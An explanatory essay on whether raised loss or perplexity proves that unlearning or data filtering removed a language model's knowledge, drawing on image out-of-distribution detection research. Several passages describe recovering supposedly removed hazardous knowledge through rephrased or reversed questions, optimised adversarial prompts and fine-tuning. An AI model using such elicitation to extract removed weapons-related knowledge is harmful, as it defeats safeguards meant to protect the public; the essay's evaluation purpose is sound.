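# How trustworthy are likelihood scores as evidence that a capability is gone?

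## Loss, unlearning and what it means for a capability to be gone

Language models learn some things from their training text that their developers don't want them to learn, such as private facts about people or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers can try to remove that knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or try to keep it out of the training data. Either way, they then have to show that it worked. The easiest way is to compute how much probability the model gives to text containing the unwanted knowledge. If the probability has dropped, which means the loss has gone up, they often conclude that the knowledge is gone. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends a lot on what "gone" means.

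In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to stop answering questions about four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. Their method, JensUn++, teaches the model to reply with a stock refusal that begins "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify". The negative log-likelihood on the questions it was meant to forget was higher after training, and they interpreted this as "demonstrating targeted knowledge removal".

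But a model that has learned to open with "Unfortunately" has less probability left for all other openings, including the correct answer. The loss on the correct answer would go up whether or not the fact was still in the weights. The paper does not rely on this number. Its main results come from a second language model that judges the replies to many rephrasings of each question and counts a fact as forgotten only if no reply reveals it. By that test, the share of facts revealed fell from 95% to 3%.

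In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) plot the loss on biology articles and likewise label higher values as stronger removal, though they also run other tests. For a proof, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) defines forgetting as a drop in a model's "knowledge score" to a set threshold. Its example of such a score is the average log-likelihood of the reference answers, the fixed wordings that the evaluator has chosen as correct.

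### Scoring a sentence by hand

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole sequence then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

This product is the likelihood of the text. It shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, so people take its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. That sum is the total loss, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token loss, which is what "loss" means below unless a total is stated. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing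 among seven equally likely tokens.

Suppose someone asks how long Challenger's final flight lasted, and the reference answer is "It lasted 73 seconds." The probabilities below are invented. The middle column is for a model that has learned to refuse, and the last is for a model that has lost the number.

| Token | Original model | Learned to refuse | Lost the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
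| lasted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 73 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| seconds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total loss (nats) | 3.55 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| Loss per token | 0.71 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Perplexity | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The two altered models get exactly the same score, but the refusing one still gives "73" a 40% probability once anything gets it past the first word.

Peleg and colleagues found a case much like the middle column. JensUn++ normally includes a step that trains the model to switch to the refusal after the first few tokens of the true answer. When they left that step out, the training loss still fell below one in a million, so the refusal must have taken nearly all the probability on the training questions. Yet the judge found that at least one rephrased question still drew out the answer for 48% of the Challenger facts, compared with none when the step was included.

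Papers differ on whether they sum or average over tokens. *Confess What You Know* (2026) defines the loss on an answer as the sum over its tokens, while the knowledge score in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* is an average. A sum grows with every extra token, so a long answer can look more "forgotten" than a short one just because it is longer. Image researchers mostly report bits per dimension, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of values in the image. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Some image models assign a probability density rather than a probability. Because a density can exceed 1, the loss of these models can be negative.

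### How developers remove knowledge or keep it out

The simplest removal method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, which is the data whose influence the developer wants to erase. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls such methods "notoriously unstable at scale", and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In a simple classifier, an example keeps changing the weights at full strength even after the probability of its correct label has fallen close to zero. The model therefore continues to change long after it has nothing left to forget, and a language model ends up writing gibberish. A high forget loss after gradient ascent is also weak evidence that a capability is gone, because the method directly maximises that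 loss.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a fix, minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

over the forget set. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being changed gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. As the ratio of the two falls, the push on that example fades, so the model drifts much more slowly towards collapse. The target is still a low probability for one particular answer.

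Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to shift its activations on hazardous text at one layer towards a fixed, scaled-up random vector. This makes the activations hard for later layers to use. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

Data filtering happens before training. A classifier goes through the training text, and the developer removes whatever it flags. Labelling the text accurately is difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that catches 98% of the text it should, but only 44% of its flags are correct, so using it removes more than 8% of the training data.

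Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, is meant to confine the knowledge to parameters that the developer can later delete. They set aside some neurons and attention heads, let text labelled as belonging to the target subject update only those, and set them to zero when training ends. Text that the classifier was unsure about is left unlabelled and can update all the parameters. In their experiments, the target-subject text in this unlabelled data still mostly changed the set-aside parameters, which helps explain why labelling mistakes affect the method less than they affect filtering.

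### What "gone" can mean

The weakest claim is that the model no longer produces the content when asked in the ordinary way. A refusal is enough to satisfy this claim. If the knowledge is still in the model, this should be called suppression.

A much stronger claim is that the model would never output the content, under any prompt and over any number of attempts. No standard language model literally meets this condition, because its last step gives every token a probability above zero. "It lasted 73 seconds" therefore always has some chance of appearing, and even a model that was never trained on text about Challenger could produce 73 by chance. A workable version of the claim is that no prompt, except one that supplies the answer, elicits the content more often than the same prompt would from a model that never learned it.

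The gap between absence by default and absence from all outputs can be very large. Peleg and colleagues applied RMU to the Challenger facts using only direct questions ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). On new wordings of those questions, the model revealed 4% of the facts, down from 92%. The figure was 80% when they added indirect questions, which never name the shuttle, and 100% when they reversed the questions, giving the fact and asking which event it belonged to. *GONE* (2026) similarly distinguishes "shallow" unlearning, a refusal at the surface, from "deep" unlearning, in which the model can no longer work out the fact from paraphrases, inverse relations or chains of reasoning. Its test for deep unlearning still examines only what the model writes.

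The strongest claim is that the capability is gone from the weights, so that restoring it takes as much data or computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it. A model can need little of either to recover a capability, even when its outputs show no sign of it. Li and colleagues had that worry about the unlearning method RMU. Their treated models scored close to chance on hazardous questions, and simple classifiers trained on the internal activations did only slightly better than chance. Still, because the method had changed only three layers, they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

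A safety claim about an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, must address how hard it is to recover the removed capability. The developer cannot control what people do with the downloaded model, and fine-tuning is common. If a short fine-tuning run restores the knowledge, removing it provided very little protection.

For a hosted model, which users reach only through the company's interface, absence from all outputs should be enough, provided it holds against determined users. Li and colleagues assume such an attacker, who sees the output tokens and their scores but not the activations. Absence by default is too weak, since a determined user will rephrase. If the host sells fine-tuning, customers get some of the access they would have with a downloaded model. The effort needed to recover the capability then matters again, unless the host repeats the removal on each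 customer's tuned model before serving it, which is roughly what Li and colleagues suggest.

### Measurements and benchmarks

A likelihood score is the probability a model assigns to a fixed piece of text. Computing it requires one pass through the model and no judge. Sampling means having the model write its own answers and counting how often the content appears. Elicitation is an attempt to recover the capability by searching for prompts that work, reading the model's internal activations or fine-tuning it.

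Sampling on ordinary questions gives direct evidence about whether a capability is absent by default, a determined search over prompts about whether it is absent from all outputs, and fine-tuning about how hard it is to recover. A likelihood score gives only the probability of one wording after one prompt, so drawing a conclusion about any of the three takes further argument. Elicitation can also mislead, because a fine-tuning run or a heavily optimised prompt may teach the model what it seems to uncover, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) document in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

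Three benchmarks are used constantly in this work. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. A model first learns all of them and then has to forget some. Because the authors are invented, it is easy to train a comparison model that has never seen the forgotten ones. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" of the field. In MUSE, the model also learns the material first and has to forget it afterwards, but the material is news articles and Harry Potter texts. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets knowledge that models acquired in their original training. Its published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security.

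WMDP results are usually not independent of loss, because they too are calculated from likelihoods. Li and colleagues show the model a question with four options and take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest score as the next token, so the model never writes an answer. If it gives the four letters probabilities of 2%, 5%, 1% and 3%, and the other 89% goes to tokens that are not answers, the evaluator marks it as having chosen B. The accuracy therefore depends on how the four likelihoods compare and ignores how small they all are. Tests of what a model has kept can also rely on likelihoods. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) scores MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by ranking the answers by perplexity.

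On this measure, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. The verdict depends on which likelihood the evaluator compares, though they may be right in many cases. Feng and colleagues scored the same biology questions both by letter and by the average log-probability of each answer's full text. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to recover the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by full text, and the difference was clearest for NPO.

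Results with adversarial prompts also depended on how answers were scored. With an optimised string of tokens in front of each question, an unlearned model reached 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the scores of the answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. In another experiment, they searched for short suffixes that would bring out the correct answer and counted how often they found one. The search succeeded slightly less often on the unlearned models than on the original when the correct letter only had to score higher than the other three, and far less often when it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write the answer out, the search tended to succeed more often on models treated with NPO than on the original.

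## Why generative models can give unfamiliar data a high likelihood

A low likelihood is good evidence of ignorance only if models give high likelihoods to data like their training data and low ones to everything else. Long before anyone tried to make a language model forget, researchers relied on that assumption to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different source than the training data. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed flagging any input to which a model of the training data gives a low density. When researchers at DeepMind tried this on modern image models in 2018, the models gave higher likelihoods to OOD images than to images like those they were trained on.

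### House numbers beat the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image model that can compute the exact density of any picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its loss, which is lower when the model gives a picture a higher likelihood. The loss was 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs left out of training and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Another Glow, trained on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, had a loss of 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

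A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image, because each colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Going by these averages, the model gives a house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a photograph, a factor with nearly a thousand digits. A few odd images can't explain this gap, because the house numbers' scores are higher as a whole.

Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), behaved the same way. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, using the same chain rule as a language model. A VAE models pictures through a compressed code, and its likelihood is only approximate. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, it also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on.

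The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so someone who tested only that case would have concluded that likelihood can detect unfamiliar data.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows gave nearly the same result. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

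### Simple data is easy to predict

Glow is a normalizing flow, which means that it turns a picture into random-looking noise by a transformation $f$ that can be run backwards. The log density of a picture is the sum of two terms:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log density of the resulting noise, usually under a standard Gaussian. The second term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around the picture. In the original Glow model, the stretching term accounted for the whole advantage of the house numbers. But the house numbers still got higher likelihoods when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that the stretching was the same for every picture, so differences in stretching can't be the only cause.

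They then approximated the log density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$. For training data from a distribution $p^*$ and unfamiliar data from $q$, with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\nabla\log p(x_0)^{\top}(\mu_q-\mu_{p^*})+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

The means of the two image collections are fairly close, so the first term was dropped. In the second term, $\nabla^2\log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log density, which is negative around a peak. If the unfamiliar data varies less than the training data, the difference in variance is also negative, so the second term is positive and the unfamiliar data gets the higher likelihood.

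The house-number images in SVHN vary less than the images in CIFAR-10. Summed over all pixel positions, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller spread. With these variances, the formula gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 under the version of Glow with constant stretching, for any setting of the weights.

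A quadratic is a crude approximation of such a complicated density, as the paper acknowledges, and the result that holds for all weights covers only that one version of Glow. Still, the approximation predicts that pulling all the pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, because it reduces the variance. The paper's experiments found this effect for both collections.

Low variance is only one way data can be simple. If neighbouring pixels have similar values, a model can predict most of a picture without any information about what it shows. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that flows mostly learn such local correlations, whatever objects are in the training pictures. Joan Serrà and colleagues found that a picture's likelihood correlates closely with how much a standard image format such as PNG can compress it.

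Something similar happens outside images. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues trained a model on DNA sequences from known classes of bacteria and tested whether its likelihoods could pick out sequences from classes it had not seen. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar item scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The model reached 0.626, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of a sequence's bases that were G or C. That share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, so a sequence could score well because of its overall composition, even if it had none of the patterns that distinguish the familiar classes.

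Newer and much better image generators still have this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as a stand-in for likelihood. The loss separated ImageNet from wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When the researchers added noise to the texture images, the model could often restore them accurately, though it had never trained on them.

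Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that also covers discrete data, and therefore text. For data from any source $Q$, the average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss from the mismatch between the model and the source. The entropy $H(Q)$ is the loss that even a perfect model of $Q$ would have. Only the mismatch is related to familiarity, but entropy can vary so much between sources that it determines which one has the lower loss.

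The 2018 measurements allow a rough estimate of the two parts, entropy and mismatch. A Glow trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The Glow trained on photographs uses 2.389 bits per dimension to encode the same house numbers, so at least 0.33 of those bits must be mismatch, or about 1,000 bits per image. The model that never saw house numbers is therefore clearly worse at modeling them than the one that did, but comparing a single model's scores on photographs and house numbers doesn't show this.

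Even a perfect model can give data from another source a higher likelihood than data from the source it models. Suppose a machine reports 100 flips of a fair coin, except that once in a thousand runs it reports 100 heads without flipping. A perfect model of this machine gives the all-heads sequence a probability of about 0.001 and every other sequence about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The model's average loss is 69 nats per sequence on this machine's output, but only 7 nats on the output of a second machine that always reports 100 heads.

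### High density with almost no probability

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a much higher likelihood than photographs, yet researchers who sample from it never get anything that looks like a house number. A coin that strongly favours heads suggests how this can happen. In a long run of flips, all heads is by far the most likely single sequence, but there are so many other sequences that it hardly ever turns up.

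*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the image results along these lines. A standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples land about $\sqrt{d}$ away, because there is far more volume further out. For a small colour picture with 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55. The log density is higher at the centre than at that distance by $d/2$, which is 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The gap between photographs and house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension, so an effect of this size could matter a lot.

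The region where the samples actually land is called the typical set. Formally, a batch of $N$ items belongs to it if its average loss is within some small $\epsilon$ of the model's entropy $H(p)$:

$$\left|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-H(p)\right|\le\epsilon$$

An input can fall outside the typical set because its likelihood is either too low or too high. An all-black image had the highest likelihood of any input that researchers tried on a model trained on FashionMNIST, but they never saw the model generate one.

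Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the problem through the shape of the region around a data point. The probability of landing in a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have an enormous density and still hold almost no probability. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. One stands for the familiar data and has nearly all the weight, $1-\delta$. It is shaped like a pancake, with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny thickness $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other stands for the unfamiliar data, has weight $\delta$, and is shaped like a needle, with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

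$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})}=\frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\delta\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the needle's centre has ten times the density of the pancake's, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

The data's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it varies appreciably, which is two for the pancake and one for the needle. Simple pictures have a lower intrinsic dimension than complicated ones, which would explain why models trained on complicated pictures give simple ones a high likelihood, but not the reverse. If a model gave high density to data that varies in more directions than its training data, that region would hold a lot of probability, and the model would generate such data.

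Training does little to prevent these thin spikes. Suppose a model puts a millionth of its probability on images of house numbers and otherwise matches the training data perfectly. Its average loss on the training data rises by only about a millionth of a nat. The log-likelihood it gives a house number is only about 14 nats lower than under a model made for house numbers, which is small compared with the gap of about 2,300 nats that Glow showed. A model can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly and still give very high densities to images it would almost never produce.

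Researchers disagree about whether to call this a failure of the model. Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that poor fit causes it. If the source of the photographs could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept for this reason that poor fit may contribute. Kamkari and colleagues object that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives its own generated clothing pictures lower likelihoods than MNIST digits, which a poor match to the training data can't explain. Both sides have a point. The density is probably wrong around the house numbers, but the error involves so little probability that neither the training loss nor the samples would reveal it.

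### Changing the units can reverse the ranking

Continuous data pose a problem that a better model cannot fix. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is then 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.6 at $x = 0.3$. Recording $x^4$ instead loses no information, but the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 5.6 at $x = 0.3$.

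Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. Under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates $f$, the density of a point becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

They then show how to pick an $f$ that produces any desired set of scores. If the scores come from a continuous function $s$ that stays above some positive number, it is enough to stretch or squeeze the last coordinate $x_D$ and keep the rest unchanged. The new coordinate $z_D$ has to grow at the rate

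$$\frac{\partial z_D}{\partial x_D}=\frac{p_X(x)}{s(x)}$$

Dividing the old density by this rate gives the desired score $s(x)$, so the true density in the new coordinates equals that score at every point. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore make the rarest objects look the most likely.

Requiring coordinates in which the data has a fixed, well-understood distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not solve this problem when the data has at least two dimensions. In a further theorem, Le Lan and Dinh construct, for any two points, a change of coordinates that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test fails along with the simple threshold because it also relies on densities.

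The theorems show that when density works, it works partly because of the coordinates. They don't show that it must fail in practice, since nobody scrambles pixel values in this way on purpose. The theorems don't apply directly to text, because a probability, unlike a density, does not change when someone relabels the outcomes. But text has a loosely similar problem, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, because its probabilities change with how a developer splits it into tokens, or with which differently worded answers an evaluator counts as the same.

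### Repairs

Most of the repairs compare the likelihood with something else. Ren and colleagues divide it by the likelihood from a background model, and flag an item if the ratio is low:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

The background model $p_{\theta_0}$ has the same architecture but is trained on damaged copies of the training data, in which wrong values replace a random share of the positions, usually 10 to 20%. The damage destroys distinctive patterns but leaves general features, such as the share of G and C in DNA, roughly intact. Positions that both models predict equally well contribute nothing to the ratio, so it mostly reflects the distinctive patterns. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the ratio clearly outperformed plain likelihood on both genomes and images.

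Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula explains why a ratio should help. On average, the entropy of the incoming data cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\mathrm{LLR}(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_{\theta_0})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

Ratios of densities also stay the same under any change of coordinates. But if the background model fits the unfamiliar data much worse than the main model does, the ratio is high and the data is wrongly classed as familiar. The result also depends on how much the background model's training data is damaged, which Ren and colleagues tune on a small sample of unfamiliar data or on simulated examples.

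Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by using an image compressor as the background model. They compare the generative model's loss on an image with the size of the compressed file, so a flat or smooth image no longer scores well just because it is easy to predict. The method needs a suitable compressor, and Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) note in *The Signal in the Noise* that many kinds of data don't have one.

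Kamkari and colleagues combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, and accept an item as familiar only if both are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image, by counting the directions in which the map does not shrink the noise to almost nothing. They compared this method with the other repairs, using the same trained flow for each. The table gives the AUROC for five pairs of image collections.

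| Trained on → unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

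Plain likelihood is almost always wrong in the first two rows and almost always right in the last two. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction help in the well-known hard cases but do worse than plain likelihood in the easy ones. This had gone unnoticed because researchers often leave the easy cases out of their comparisons, and Kamkari and colleagues suspect that both methods "overfit" to the hard ones. The ratio's weak results here don't directly contradict Ren and colleagues, who didn't use flows but models that predict one value at a time.

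The results for likelihood combined with dimension are slightly inflated because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which no one could find without examples of the unfamiliar data. Even so, the method reaches only 0.655 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from faces. It is also hard to apply to newer models. For a small colour picture, the matrix of derivatives has more than nine million entries, and Bomatter and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to compute for the most capable recent flows.

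The typicality test from Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch if its average loss is too far above or below the average on the training data. It needs neither a background model nor a compressor. They set the threshold on held-out familiar data so that about 1% of familiar batches are wrongly flagged. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches containing two house-number images and all batches containing ten.

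A test that compares average losses can't work when those averages happen to be equal. For a Glow model trained on CelebA faces, the average loss on CIFAR photographs was closer to the training average than the average loss on new faces was. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, almost the same spread of likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of 25 letters. It flagged every batch when a VAE replaced the PixelCNN, so the result can depend on the model as much as on the data.

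Li, Lu and colleagues point out that what counts as typical also depends partly on the measure chosen. Samples from a Gaussian with a large number of dimensions, $d$, have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the centre, with length zero, is highly unusual. But the average of a sample's coordinates is about zero, so the centre is ordinary by that measure. Tests of typicality are still used, though not always with likelihoods. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, screen prompts for language models by checking whether their embeddings (numerical summaries from separate text encoders) resemble those of safe text.

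### Where likelihood-based detection stands

Li, Lu and colleagues mainly study image classifiers. Some detectors flag a picture as unfamiliar when the classifier is unsure which label to give it, and others do so when the picture's internal features lie far from those of the training pictures. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence, because nothing in its training required it to represent what makes a dog different. The researchers conclude that such detectors don't measure what people want to know, which is whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

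They make a similar argument about likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item $x$ is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for in-distribution, or familiar. A model of the training data supplies only $p(x\mid\text{ID})$. Without some idea of what the unfamiliar data looks like, this can't settle the odds.

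A better model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose the familiar data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood. If the model's mean is moved far into the negative numbers, it fits the familiar data badly, but its likelihood falls steadily from left to right over the range of the data, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The same conflict appears in practice. Deliberately worsening the fit of a density model to an ImageNet classifier's internal features steadily improved detection. Among flows trained on CelebA, those that gave new faces the highest likelihoods were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

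*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood alone is the best possible detector if the unfamiliar data is spread uniformly over all possible inputs, because the numerator in the odds is then constant. But uniformly distributed pictures would look like television static, and hardly any of the unfamiliar pictures people want to detect look like that. Data that is uniform in one set of coordinates is also generally not uniform in another.

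Work from 2026 still treats the problem as open. Bomatter and colleagues call likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" for detecting unfamiliar data. They instead use a flow to turn a picture back into noise, then check whether the noise values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. An unfamiliar picture can leave visible structure in the noise even when its likelihood looks normal. In their tests on pairs of image collections, this method did better than plain likelihood and the typicality test. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) keeps likelihood but tries to correct for entropy. It proves that raising the entropy of the unfamiliar data can make likelihood a better detector, and confirms the improvement on ten pairs of collections.

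Strong results on such pairs call for some caution, because a detector may be responding to how the images were prepared. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier method that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images, which blurs them. When the developers shrank the higher-resolution images instead, the AUROC was 0.502, no better than guessing.

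*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most of the fixes for reducing a model's whole response to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that computes an item's likelihood from many smaller calculations, and compares batches of data using the results of all those calculations.

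## What a rise in loss proves and what it leaves open

The failure of likelihood on images doesn't carry over directly to unlearning, because the two tests compare different things. Someone looking for unfamiliar data uses one model, such as Glow, to score different data, such as photographs and house numbers. A developer who reports that unlearning raised the loss on some text has scored the same text with the model before and after unlearning. Using the same text both times avoids the main cause of the image failure, but this comparison has its own weaknesses.

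### The same text under two models

For a text $y$, the rise in total loss is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$\Delta L(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y)}{p_{\text{after}}(y)}$$

The average rise in loss equals the increase in the mismatch between the model and the text, because the entropy of the data cancels, as it does in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula for ratios.

If a model's loss on a text rises by 0.5 nats per token, the model has become worse at predicting that text by exactly that amount. A page of chemical formulas is much harder to predict than a form letter, but this doesn't affect the result because the evaluator compares the loss on each text only with the earlier loss on the same text. The rise doesn't show which part of the prediction got worse, because the loss reflects everything about the text, including its facts, tone and layout, and whether the model is willing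 to answer at all.

Some claims about removal involve only one model. For example, a developer who filtered virology out of the training data might report that the model has a higher loss on virology papers than on botany papers. The failure on images applies fully to this claim. Virology papers may contain more strain names and measurements that nobody could guess, so even a model trained on them would have a higher loss on them. A model without virology knowledge could also have a low loss if the papers are full of stock phrases. The developer can fix this by training a second model on the unfiltered data and comparing the two models' losses on the same papers.

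### Perplexity responds more to style than to meaning

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested likelihood as a detector of unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on one kind of text, then used its perplexity to distinguish new texts of that kind from texts of another. In twelve tests, the task stayed the same but the domain changed, for instance from film reviews to reviews of local businesses, and the AUROC ranged from 0.680 to 0.989. In two other tests, the source stayed the same but the subjects changed. The AUROC was only 0.602 for news stories from categories left out of training, and 0.754 for Wikipedia text about new classes of things.

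The news stories were hard to tell apart by vocabulary. Even a word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups scored only 0.720. But on the Wikipedia text such a classifier was almost perfect, so word counts did distinguish the groups there, and perplexity captured the difference poorly. A detector based on a topic classifier's confidence beat perplexity in both cases, scoring 0.789 and 0.888.

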